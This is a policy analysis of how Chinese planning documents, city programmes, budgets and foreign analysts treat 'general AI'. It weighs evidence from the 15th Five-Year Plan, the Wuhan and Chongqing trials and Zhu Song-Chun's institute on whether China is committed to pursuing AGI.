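In March 2026 the legislature adopted the plan for 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan notes that it was the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) mentions general AI in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. A section on improving models encourages innovation in multimodal AI, AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The next sentence calls for developing general large models and industry-specific models in parallel.

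Chinese planners use different verbs for different degrees of commitment. They promise "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, new materials and biomanufacturing. They want to "accelerate breakthroughs" in the basic theory and core technology of AI and to "fully implement" AI+, but only to explore general AI.

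The documents also use "explore" for long-term funding for basic research, computing centres outside the mainland's normal data rules, a wider scope for trademarks, a national balance sheet, and spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. In each case, officials have permission to try something, but they have not failed if nothing comes of it.

EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, renders the phrase as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". This is stronger than the Chinese, which has no word for "actively" there. The plan does use "actively explore" (积极探索) in the following chapter, about using digital technology to improve local health care.

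The newsletter AI Safety in China considers the phrase the plan's most novel addition on AI, and the first use of the term in a major national policy document since 2023. If that is right, the Communist Party's Central Committee did not use the term in the October 2025 recommendations on which the plan is based. The newsletter also considers the wording deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" does not imply an early date or confidence in any one method.

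Much of the surrounding text comes almost word for word from the AI+ document. In August 2025 the State Council had already encouraged research along several technical paths, as CSET's translators noted in their summary. The planners may have kept that idea and added that the paths should lead to general AI. If so, the change was real but small, because general AI became an official subject of research again but not a target.

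### A stronger verb for brain research

The plan's second passage on general intelligence is in a box of frontier technologies. The item on brain science ends with the task 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems". The English version in *New Vision* uses "artificial general intelligence", but the Chinese omits the word for "artificial" (人工), so the phrase is not quite the usual term. The box's item on AI covers chips, basic software, new model architectures, explainable algorithms and safety, but does not mention general AI.

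"Build" is a much firmer instruction than "explore". An organisation, the China Brain Project, also backs the item, so someone will have to report on whether China built such a system.

But the planners set no performance target. The task comes last in the item, after understanding how the brain works, building tools to measure and influence neural activity, protecting brain health and treating brain disease. A laboratory could present a platform such as BrainCog, or a later version of SpikingBrain, as a brain-inspired general intelligence system, even if it were far less capable than the large models of 2026. By using the stronger verb, the planners therefore commit the state to a line of research more than to human-level AI.

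Other parts of the plan may matter more to institutes like BIGAI than either passage. It aims to "encourage and regulate" new-type research institutions, strengthen the State Key Laboratories, and find new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus" projects, those on which experts disagree. Zhu's programme could benefit from all three, but so could research in other fields.

### What followed in 2026

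The ministers who spoke to the press during the legislature's March session mostly repeated the plan. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, none of them used the phrase about general AI. The newsletter reports that the science minister briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies that needed more research. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning commission, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, almost the same figure the State Council had set in 2017. The industry minister emphasised safety and said that AI must remain under human control.

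The Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued a plan on July 31, 2026 that repeats the national wording almost exactly. The city government aims to "explore technical paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能技术路径) and to explore systems of general agents that are trustworthy, explainable and able to evolve.

In the section on Zhu's institute, though, the city uses a stronger verb, 攻关, which officials use for a concerted effort to solve a hard technical problem. The city also wants to use general AI in public services such as hospitals, and to train specialists who can bring it to industry. It can't install a technology in hospitals while it is still looking for a path to that technology, so the plan makes sense only if "general AI" covers both a distant research aim and the agents that the institute can supply now.

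According to the plan, Chongqing wants to develop 通用人工智能芯片. Grammatically, this could mean either chips for general AI or general-purpose chips for ordinary AI.

Of the city's 13 targets for 2030, eleven are expectations and two are binding. The binding targets require that no more than 5% of training data contain illegal information and that at least 90% of model outputs pass inspection. The city also plans to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, the part of its safety policy most relevant to the kind of system Zhu wants to build.

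### The dispute over the official meaning

Hannas and Chang of CSET found that Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably, so the simplest reading is that officials also mean AGI when they use the Chinese term. The finding is good evidence of what scientists mean but weaker evidence for planners, who don't put the English abbreviation after the Chinese and write for officials with little interest in debates about human-level machines.

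The five-year plan itself offers some support for the other reading, "general-purpose AI". It repeatedly uses 通用 for things with many uses, in contrast to 专用, "specialised". It calls for both general-purpose and specialised quantum computers, and for both general large models and specialised ones for particular industries. A reader with these examples in mind would naturally take 通用人工智能 to mean AI with many uses.

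Zilan Qian points out that the planners mention general AI in one sentence and general-purpose large models in the next, and treat the two differently. Companies are to develop the large models and put them to use in valuable applications, while China must still find a path to general AI. If the terms meant the same thing, the planners would be telling the country to search for a technology it was already deploying. EUCLERA's translation makes the same distinction, using "general AI" in the first sentence and "general-purpose large language models" in the second.

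Qian's argument shows that in 2026 the planners meant something beyond existing large models, but not necessarily human-level AI. They could have meant a system that is more autonomous, acts in the physical world and learns new jobs more easily, but is still far less capable than a person. AI Safety in China uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the same connotations.

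No single translation suits all the documents.

| Document | Wording | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | "Mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI" | Open: a research topic with no stated level of ability |
| Politburo summary, April 2023 | "Attach importance to the development of general AI" | Open, though large models were probably the occasion |
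| Beijing measures, May 2023 | "General AI such as large models"; "new paths" to general AI | Both |
| Industry ministry funding round, 2023 | General AI as one of four subjects | General-purpose AI |
| Anhui action plan, 2023–2025 | General AI in the title | General-purpose AI |
| Shanghai call for projects, April 2025 | Research projects on general AI | Open |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, chapter 12, March 2026 | "Explore development paths for general AI" | More than existing large models, perhaps AGI |
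| 15th Five-Year Plan, brain science item, March 2026 | "Build brain-inspired general intelligence systems" | A system modelled on the brain, at no stated level |
| Chongqing AI plan, July 2026 | "Explore technical paths for general AI"; use of general AI in public services | Both |

The more a document deals with industry and services, the better "general-purpose AI" fits. "AGI" is more plausible where officials write about basic research, and scientists are most likely to have supplied the wording in those passages.

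The *People's Daily* has printed the ambitious reading of general AI, but a signed article by a scientist does not define the term for the government. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote the newspaper's February 2025 article on the move from weak to strong AI. Gao also called AI a strategic commanding height in the competition between great powers. Zhu's October 2026 article in the same newspaper defined general AI as human-level or better.

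None of the three national documents defines general AI. Chongqing comes closest by listing three abilities it expects the technology to have. One of them, making decisions driven by values, comes from the theory of Zhu, whose institute the city is paying to build general AI.

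## Money, computing power and city trials

China's five-year plan calls only for exploring paths to general AI. Governments' spending is a better guide to how much they want it, although published figures for the main laboratories are incomplete.

### The laboratories' resources

In its July 2026 brochure, BIGAI offers recruits a high-performance GPU platform but doesn't give the platform's size, a total budget or the number of staff. CSET's profile gives a figure of 1,000 staff, but that is the capacity of the premises. The best clue to the budget is the several hundred million dollars in research funding that Zhu has reportedly received since 2020. For example, $300 million over five years would be $60 million a year, or about 420 million yuan, which would pay for a very good research institute but not for the data centres in which leading companies train their models.

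The start-ups in the brochure have raised their own money. 暗物智能, which builds and runs AI computing centres, has raised more than 1 billion yuan. 德塔智能, which makes models for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan. This funding shows that investors expect Zhu's circle to produce something it can sell, but it is not part of the institute's research budget.

The clearest figure for BAAI's spending dates from 2019, when Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* reported that the institute had promised to support 100 outstanding AI scientists a year until 2021 with more than 500,000 yuan each. A hundred such grants cost at least 50 million yuan a year, but this was only one scheme, and it did not include the computing power for models such as Wu Dao. More money also can't easily get BAAI controlled American technology, because the United States has put it on the Entity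 List, as The Wire China notes, and American companies need a licence to sell it such technology.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is easier to establish than its costs. High Capacity credits it and similar local laboratories with a key role in basic research, technical standards and training. Peng Cheng Laboratory's February 2025 job advertisements show what it would pay a leading scholar to return to China, but not how many scholars accepted.

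### City budgets and company budgets

Beijing's science and technology commission sets up and manages the city's new-type research institutions, so its budget limits what it can give BIGAI and BAAI. The commission plans to spend 10.34 billion yuan in 2026, 8.9% more than it planned for 2025, according to 北京市科学技术委员会's *2026年度部门预算信息公开*. Greater support for new-type institutions is one reason for the increase, but the total increase is only about 840 million yuan, and the commission also wants more money for basic research grants and drug manufacturing.

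The laboratories can also get money from ministries, companies and other city departments. The city government plans to spend a total of 47.96 billion yuan on science and technology in 2026, according to *关于北京市2025年预算执行情况和2026年预算的报告* (韩, 2026). That has to cover national laboratories, science parks and basic research in every field.

American companies spend far more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists capital spending plans of as much as $740 billion for the same four companies.

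That is about $84 million an hour. The commission's annual budget of 10.34 billion yuan is worth $1.48 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, so the four companies would spend that much in less than 18 hours.

| Budget | Amount | Time in which the four US companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| BIGAI, on the assumption above | $60 million a year | 43 minutes |
| Central government's AI research "megaproject" | About $300 million in all | Under 4 hours |
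| Beijing's science and technology commission, 2026 | $1.48 billion | 17.5 hours |
| Beijing city government, all science and technology, 2026 | $6.9 billion | 3.4 days |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI investment, yearly average | $18 billion | 9 days |

The comparison is inexact because the American companies' spending includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and much of the commission's budget has nothing to do with AI. Salaries and construction also cost less in China. None of these adjustments would come close to closing a gap of 500 to 1.

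The last row of the table shows that companies spend the most in China too. In February 2025, Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of 127 billion a year, or about twelve times the commission's budget. According to Chan, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, describes AGI as certain and as a step towards superintelligence. Of the Chinese organisations that openly name AGI as a goal, the one investing the most in it may therefore be a private company.

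Governments also invest in companies. Dou reports in *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* that Beijing launched a fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics in February 2025. The fund can run for 15 years, so it would average less than 7 billion yuan a year even if the city raised the full amount. It is meant to steer private capital into key technologies and into bringing them to market, so a robot maker could qualify as easily as a laboratory working on general intelligence.

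According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the industry ministry's 2023 funding round was also modest, with clusters of 1,024 processors, about a hundredth the size of American ones.

Zhu could fairly defend his research plan by replying that small budgets suit his small-data approach. But if national leaders believed that BIGAI could deliver something as important as the atomic bomb, they could increase its budget many times over at little cost to the state.

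### Wuhan's general AI platform

Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in May 2025 that outsiders were overlooking the most important trial, in the inland city of Wuhan. They said Chinese institutes were putting AI to work throughout the city so that the AI could develop into AGI by learning from factories, services and residents.

The trial began as an industrial project, the "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", which CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced in May 2021. The platform was to be the basis for 自主可控通用人工智能, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese policy writing, 自主可控 normally means that China controls a technology and does not depend on foreign suppliers, though the English could suggest a machine that governs itself. The partners' immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's industry, commerce and research.

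Much of this was running by 2025. The Wuhan AI Computing Center opened in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops and had expanded to 400 by September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. One NVIDIA H100 processor has a capacity of about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so if the center measures its capacity the same way, it is equivalent to about 400 H100s. That is enough for useful research and many business services, but far too little to train a leading model in 2026.

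CSET also cites a projection that the city's total capacity would reach 30 exaflops, or 30,000 petaflops, in 2025, the highest of any Chinese city. By the same calculation, that equals about 30,000 H100s. Several operators, including China Telecom and China Mobile, share the capacity. The supercomputing center next door mainly serves fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and defence. It ranks near the top worldwide on a test of how fast machines search a network of connected data, but that test is a poor measure of how well it would train a neural network.

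In December 2021, CASIA set up an institute in the zone called Wuhan AI Research, with a planned team of 200. The institute worked with CASIA and Huawei to develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data and that its developers say has 100 billion parameters. By September 2024 the AI Computing Center was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. One of its projects, by Wuhan University and Huawei, interprets satellite images.

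The city counted 995 "AI enterprises" in 2023. According to a note by CSET, these companies use AI services rather than write AI software, so the number is evidence of AI adoption.

CSET's larger argument depends on how adoption could lead to general intelligence. CASIA's Zidong Taichu center says it wants AI that is "evolvable" and suited to "open and complex environments", and CSET sees these qualities as the main difference from Western models trained on fixed collections of text. For example, a factory might use a model to find faulty parts. Workers would correct its mistakes, engineers would add the corrections to the training data, and the next version would find more faults.

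Companies everywhere improve products this way. To become more general, the model would also have to apply what it learned about faulty parts to a very different job, such as planning a delivery route. CSET gives no measurements of such transfer in Wuhan, so its account describes what the developers hope will happen.

### The social simulator

Peking University opened an institute in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute set out to build a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), with Wuhan as the test bed. Its executive director is Wu Zhiqiang, a former professor of electrical engineering at Wright State University in Ohio.

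The simulator fills a three-dimensional virtual city with agents that stand for residents and organisations. Each agent has values and can respond to the others. Officials can test a rule change in the simulator. For example, they could close a bridge at rush hour, see which routes the simulated commuters choose, and compare the result with the effect of a higher toll. Zhu says this would solve a basic problem in social science, which is that researchers can't run a city twice under different policies.

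These simulations are hard to check. Engineers can adjust the agents until they reproduce last year's traffic, but the agents may still react wrongly to a policy that nobody has tried. A convincing test would compare predictions published in advance with what residents then did. The descriptions CSET quotes contain no such test.

| Part of the Wuhan trial | In place by May 2025 | Still an aim |
|---|---|---|
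| Computing | AI center of 400 petaflops; supercomputing center; telecom companies' centers | 30 exaflops across the city during 2025 |
| CASIA's large model | Version 3.0, in use | A model that evolves into AGI |
| Services for companies | About 300 clients of the AI center | AI throughout the city's economy |
| Social simulator | Version 1.0, released in October 2024 | An "operating model" for a society of people and machines |
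| Expansion | Trials in Wuhan | Deployment across Hubei province and then China |

CSET describes the two projects as coming together at an October 2024 forum on AGI, industry and social governance. The forum is weak evidence that they share a system, especially since CASIA relies on a large model while Zhu's group promotes small data.

CSET also overstates the evidence for state support. It says a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirms state backing for the simulator. The passage it quotes invites research on realistic simulations with many agents, which a robotics team could also do, and does not mention Wuhan. CSET cites a Tsinghua simulation called AgentSociety as a sign that the project is spreading, but AgentSociety's agents run on large language models, the technology Zhu criticises. A better sign of central interest is the body that backed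 the October forum, a "National Intelligent Social Governance Experimental Comprehensive Base", although its title refers to governance rather than AGI.

The trial has advanced since the CSET study. According to Zhu, by July 2026 a Wuhan development zone was using the simulator with data on about a million residents. BIGAI's brochure lists a million agents as the minimum for simulating a very large city, and Wuhan has more than 13 million people.

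The brochure gives results for many of BIGAI's other products, such as a 40% gain in teachers' efficiency at preparing lessons and a study service for 1.48 million China Telecom users. For the simulator, it lists only attention from an American think tank and a feature in *Science*. The brochure would have been an obvious place to report any improvement the simulator had already made to traffic or policy in Wuhan.

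A second city, Chongqing, also wants Zhu's institute there to build a simulator. CSET expected a national rollout, partly because Wuhan AI Research describes its mission as "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country". Wuhan has been a starting point before, hosting the first of China's innovation centres for high-technology firms in 1987. So far, though, the idea has spread through Zhu's network and a city's decision, not a central order.

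### Party values

Hannas and colleagues' most serious claim is that developers are giving the Wuhan systems the Communist Party's values, partly to protect the Party's priorities. The AI would then explore its surroundings and learn in ways that suit the Party.

The evidence they cite is thin, and none of it identifies a Party doctrine in the software. One source is their own earlier report on Chinese critics of large language models. Another is the paper on the Tong Test, which includes "social value" and "group value" among the things an agent should care about. Concern for the group would fit Party discipline, but it would also fit Confucian ethics or ordinary social rules. They also cite Zhu's January 2025 interview on controlling the narrative, which is mainly about how American claims affect investors and scientists.

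CSET's argument from China's political setting is stronger. State ideology is pervasive there, and regulators already vet chatbots before the public can use them, so the developers of a public system in Wuhan could hardly give it values that the Party rejects. CSET's claim is therefore plausible as a prediction, though CSET has not shown that anyone has done what it describes.

Officials could also use the simulator for political control without giving its agents any political values. Zhu has said that it can monitor population flows and provide early warnings, which would help police as well as traffic planners. The Tsinghua team used its own simulation to study the spread of inflammatory messages. Zhu insists that the Wuhan system is a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society, and he rejects the labels "city brain" and "digital twin", two names for systems that pool a city's data.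 In making this distinction, he does not say who will receive the warnings or what they will do with them.

### Chips, data centres and open models

In February 2026, Chan proposed three signs that would suggest Beijing was racing to AGI: importing as many advanced chips as possible, bringing computing power under central control, and closing China's AI models to outsiders. He saw none of them at the time.

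After Washington relaxed its export controls on NVIDIA's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to favour China's own chip industry, according to Brookings. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and the American chips are also more powerful. A government that expected the AGI race to end within two or three years would have good reason to buy every H200 it could get.

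A government that expected a longer race might refuse the H200s because Washington could stop the sales again, so a domestic industry may be worth several years of weaker models. In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, suggests several other possible reasons, including fear of hidden backdoors and a supply of smuggled chips. He also wonders whether Beijing has concluded that piling up processors is not the way to AGI, in which case it could turn down the H200s and still want AGI. Lifting its limits wouldn't necessarily show that Beijing wants AGI either, because it might do so simply to meet demand for chatbots and other AI+ services.

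Chan found no sign that the government was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. China is building a national computing network, which includes the centres in Wuhan, but Chan describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. Sinolytics, a consultancy, found in March 2025 that technical problems and inefficient institutions were holding the network back.

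Even a finished network might not help build AGI. Processors training a single large model have to exchange results constantly, and long distances between cities slow those exchanges. A network spread across cities is better suited to many separate jobs, such as answering users' questions or running a company's software.

CSIS argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them. Brookings describes American clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese cluster of 300,000 would take only 6.5% of the 4.6 million accelerators in the CSIS estimate, though it would need more to make up for weaker chips. Officials could quietly steer that many to one favoured laboratory without seizing the whole industry. Alibaba and Tencent would keep their data centres, and an observer watching for a takeover would miss the shift.

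The evidence on open models has changed the most since February. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping again promoted open source and described AI as a public good. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models. But public reports indicated that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced Chinese models, and Asia Society warns that support for openness may be less durable than the laboratories believe. In December 2026, the best models available to download were still Chinese.

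Export restrictions would be a real change in policy, but they could have several causes. Officials might fear that foreign hackers would use the models, or want something to trade in negotiations with Washington. They might also be responding to American limits on foreign access, such as the June 2026 order that Zhu complained about. Companies have their own reasons to close models. Brookings explains that Chinese developers give models away to attract users and then sell them services. A company that caught up with its American rivals might prefer to charge for its best model, regardless of what the government wanted.

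Openness can mislead as well, since a laboratory may publish one model and keep a stronger one for itself.

Chan's signs are also designed to detect a race based on large models, where chips and data centres are the main constraint. They would be little help in detecting a state's efforts if it were relying on Zhu's agents or brain-inspired systems. Such a state would need long-term funding for laboratories, robots and cities willing to act as test beds. It could provide all of these while limiting chip imports, leaving data centres in private hands and letting companies publish their models.

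## What analysts infer from the institutes' existence

Foreign analysts have studied the same laboratories, papers and policies and reached three different conclusions. Some think the Chinese state is committed to AGI, and others think AGI is a low priority for it. Zilan Qian thinks the leaders are curious about AGI and that scientists are promoting the idea to them. These conclusions depend largely on how much each analyst infers about the government from an institute it backs, such as BIGAI.

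### From backing an institute to wanting AGI

The shortest argument from BIGAI to a national commitment has four premises:

1. A public institute exists to build AGI.
2. Chinese governments created the institute and pay for it.
3. Governments pay for an institute because they share its goal.
4. Whatever those governments want, the Chinese state wants.

BIGAI satisfies the first two, at least on its own definition of general AI. The third is weaker. Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported for Asia Society from the World AI Conference in July 2026, writes that China assesses its regional leaders on jobs, growth in businesses and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. BIGAI can help with the first three of these even if it never builds AGI.

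The fourth premise treats the state as a single actor. Qian suggests that anyone who wonders how devoted China is to AGI should ask "what do you mean by AGI, and who do you mean by China?" In BIGAI's case, "China" means a city, two ministries and two universities.

State funding alone also doesn't show that a government is committed to a researcher's ideas. The Pentagon funded Zhu's research when he worked in Los Angeles, but few people would conclude that the US government was committed to his theory of intelligence.

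BIGAI is still some evidence of commitment. Its weight depends on how likely such an institute would be if the state had no special interest in AGI:

odds of commitment afterwards = odds beforehand × P(institute | commitment) / P(institute | no commitment)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 30% estimate that the state is committed to AGI. The observer thinks a committed state would have such an institute 95% of the time, and a state that merely spends heavily on AI would have one 60% of the time. The institute is then about 1.6 times as likely to exist if the state is committed, so its existence raises the estimate only to about 40%. A giant state computing cluster reserved for AGI research would be much stronger evidence. If a committed state had a 50% chance of building one and an uncommitted state had a 2% chance, the ratio would be 25 and the estimate would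 rise from 30% to 91%.

### The case for a strong commitment

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET also draw on evidence beyond BIGAI. In a 2023 CSET publication, they read the State Council's 2017 plan as announcing an intent to create AGI. Hannas and colleagues add in their Wuhan study that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large models, and their surveys found research on every ability that AGI might need. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that both sides are "talking the same endgame". Each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation, but it would be odd for so many to suggest the same goal by chance.

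The pieces of evidence in this argument are not independent, which weakens it. Several involve Song-Chun Zhu, who directs BIGAI, chairs the Chongqing institute's council, is chief scientist in Wuhan and co-wrote a quarter of the papers that CSET chose as responses to the weaknesses of large models. Much of the rest could result from broad government funding, since heavy spending on every branch of AI will produce research on most of what AGI would need. "Announced" also seems too strong a word for one research topic in the 2017 plan.

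Hannas and Chang have a good answer to the objection that budgets are small. A government unsure which route to AGI will work has reason to fund several, and Hannas and colleagues point to pragmatic reasons for doing so. The lack of one giant programme could therefore reflect doubt about the method rather than the goal. But a government that doubted whether AGI was possible or worth having might spend its money the same way.

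In an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis, Matthew Johnson addresses the sceptics' main evidence, the official emphasis on applications. He argues that research and deployment are parts of one strategy, in which wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy while frontier research gives China control over the technology. On this view, putting AI into factories does not mean that China is indifferent to AGI. Johnson calls BIGAI a "flagship hub" of the state's pursuit of AGI.

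Johnson is right that the two aims are compatible, because a company that sells AI to factories earns money for its next model. That answers an objection, but it isn't evidence that the leadership has adopted AGI as a goal. For that evidence, he relies heavily on texts that don't mention AGI. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, and Johnson writes that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He also describes Xi's remarks of April 2025 as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, and finds "applied AGI" in the AI+ policy.

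Johnson argues that the 2017 plan included general AI in "new-generation AI", so later references to new-generation AI include it too. By the same reasoning, they would include every other topic in the plan, and nobody could tell which ones the leaders cared about. Johnson counts documents as evidence for his view whether or not they use the term "general AI".

Johnson treats Shanghai's call for general AI projects, which listed embodied and brain-inspired intelligence as subfields, as part of a national signal because it came out in the same month as the Politburo's study session on AI. But Shanghai published the call on April 21, 2025, four days before the session. Johnson also predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents. The five-year plan came five months after his analysis and set no target for general AI.

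### The case for a low priority

Kyle Chan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same institutes. In February 2026, he considered whether Beijing might be running a secret AGI programme. He noted that BIGAI and its counterparts in Chongqing and Hefei work in the open, that a think tank under the industry ministry had just published a report discussing AGI, and that company founders constantly use the term. A government that wanted to hide the goal would probably have told them to stop.

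This is a good argument against a secret programme but not against a public one. The United States, for example, announced its plan to go to the Moon. A government can also fund a secret laboratory alongside public ones.

Chan attributes the leaders' lack of urgency to what people in China expect from AI. Chinese technology leaders rarely predict AGI as soon as their American counterparts do, and they doubt that the first country to reach it would keep its lead. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued at a summit at Tsinghua that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Chan thinks officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, where nobody "won" and what mattered was who made the most of the technology.

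Leaders who shared Yao's view could let American companies pay for the search for AGI and catch up later. This approach would fail if the first AGI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, as many in Silicon Valley expect. But Yao works for a company, so his opinion is only indirect evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

*China's next five-year bet on AI*, which Rebecca Arcesati wrote shortly before the legislature adopted the five-year plan, gives reason to doubt Chan's comparison with electricity. Arcesati heads technology research at MERICS, a German institute for the study of China. She writes that the Party sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology", because leaders expect it to run through every industry and public service and to help with problems from ageing to climate change. That makes AI a bigger bet than Chan's comparison suggests, but it is still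 a bet on adoption, which Arcesati contrasts with the American "quest for superintelligence".

Chan did not change his view after China's legislature approved the plan's new line about exploring paths to general AI in March. On April 16, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", which is slightly too strong given that line. By comparison, he calls China's effort to make its own advanced chips "Manhattan Project-like". The government supports a string of equipment makers, Huawei coordinates the factories, and planners have promised extraordinary measures. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which NVIDIA had held 90% or more before 2023.

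The Chinese state has made no effort on AGI comparable to its chip programme. Someone who considers chips the main obstacle to AGI could count that programme as part of an AGI effort, but China would want its own chips for phones, cars and weapons anyway.

ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025 between a Believer and a Skeptic was decided in the Skeptic's favour. Its anonymous author found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it. The largest figure the Believer cited was 1 trillion yuan over five years, from a Bank of China programme. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory helped chair the programme's launch, and every major ministry sent a representative. The Skeptic replied that the money would also go to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks prefer safe technologies to speculative research.

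To meet the debate's demanding test, policymakers had to believe that AI would probably be able to surpass people in essentially every area of thinking within years, not decades, and that this justified very large investments. A government could fail this test and still be committed to building AGI by 2050.

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They add that the top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. This is good evidence against a race, but it is compatible with patient support for a few laboratories. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also advocate that Washington cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, and they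 argue that American companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

### Curious leaders and ambitious scientists

Qian, writing after the legislature adopted the plan, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian takes the plan's line about exploring general AI more seriously than Chan does, but notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Prominent advisers also have other priorities. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thinks that getting useful AI to everyone matters more for China than pursuing AGI.

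In Qian's account, scientists who want AGI describe their work in the language of official policy. Academics publish reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, public data and scientific research. Officials can then support the work for their own reasons. MERICS (2026) describes a similar mix of motives in embodied AI, where policymakers hope for growth, economic and military power and, "possibly", AGI.

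This account fits the institutes better than the other two. It explains how BIGAI can pursue an extreme goal with public money while national policy remains cautious. It is harder to show that the scientists have persuaded any of China's top leaders.

### Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo

Qian's most direct example is the study session of April 25, 2025, when Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo on AI. In Zheng's view, AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust when they change. This is close to what Zhu and other advocates of embodied AI want to build.

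Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Zheng also "put forward suggestions", but does not describe them. Three months later, at a conference in Shanghai, he proposed AI systems that take a broad objective, divide it into tasks, act, and use the results to improve their own behaviour. He may have proposed the same thing to the Politburo, but the published record doesn't show it.

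The way the Party prepares these sessions is a bigger problem for Qian's example. Party officials choose the lecturer and help shape the lecture to suit the leader's priorities, as ChinaTalk explains. One professor spent more than three months preparing for a session in 2013, and a lecturer may go through three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually spread views that the leader already holds. The choice of Zheng is therefore better evidence of Xi's interests than of Zheng's influence.

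Helen Toner of CSET concluded from the choice of Zheng that the leaders' interests did not include AGI. In DigiChina's forum on the session, she called him an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, fields that were not booming at the time. But Zheng had also worked on robotics and gave a talk on embodied intelligence in 2023, so he was an up-to-date choice for leaders who thought AGI needs a body and an equally good one for leaders who only wanted better factory robots.

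The premier had included embodied AI in his annual report in March 2025, a month before Zheng's lecture, so Zheng can't have introduced the leadership to it.

### Phrases that travel

Qian also finds scientists' ideas in the 2026 plan. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua said in a 2025 speech on AGI that swarms of agents create "collective intelligence" (群体智能), and the plan encourages innovation in 群体智能, usually translated as "swarm intelligence". But the State Council had already made swarm intelligence a goal in 2017, so Zhang may have taken the term from the planners. Qian's other example, the pairing of general and industry-specific models, could have reached the plan through the industry ministry rather than Zhou Bowen. If scientists deliberately use official language, as Qian argues, overlaps like these are likely no matter who influenced whom.

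Unusual phrases are better evidence of influence than common ones. The AI policies of Beijing and Chongqing both contain Zhu's idea of AI driven by values, so he almost certainly influenced both. The nearest equivalent in the national plan is the task of building "brain-inspired general intelligence systems", which resembles what Mu-ming Poo and other brain scientists were proposing in 2016. That resemblance is better evidence of upward influence than either of Qian's examples.

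A phrase can also change meaning when officials adopt it from scientists. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted in DigiChina's forum that Xi had described AI as a "global public good", a term scientists had used in an international statement on AI safety. ChinaTalk points out that the scientists were referring to safety, since preventing a disaster protects every country. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI and about spreading the technology to poorer countries. He also said "international", not "global", in the original Chinese. Officials could similarly use "general AI" to mean something more practical than scientists do.

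### What Zhu's lobbying implies

Zhu, an institute director, has urged the state to give AI the kind of priority it once gave to nuclear weapons. His appeal implies that China does not yet have a national AI programme with that priority.

Lobbying alone doesn't show that Zhu had little support, since the heads of large programmes also ask for more money. But he was asking for a change in status, from one research project among many to a national mission, and that request makes little sense if the leadership had already granted it.

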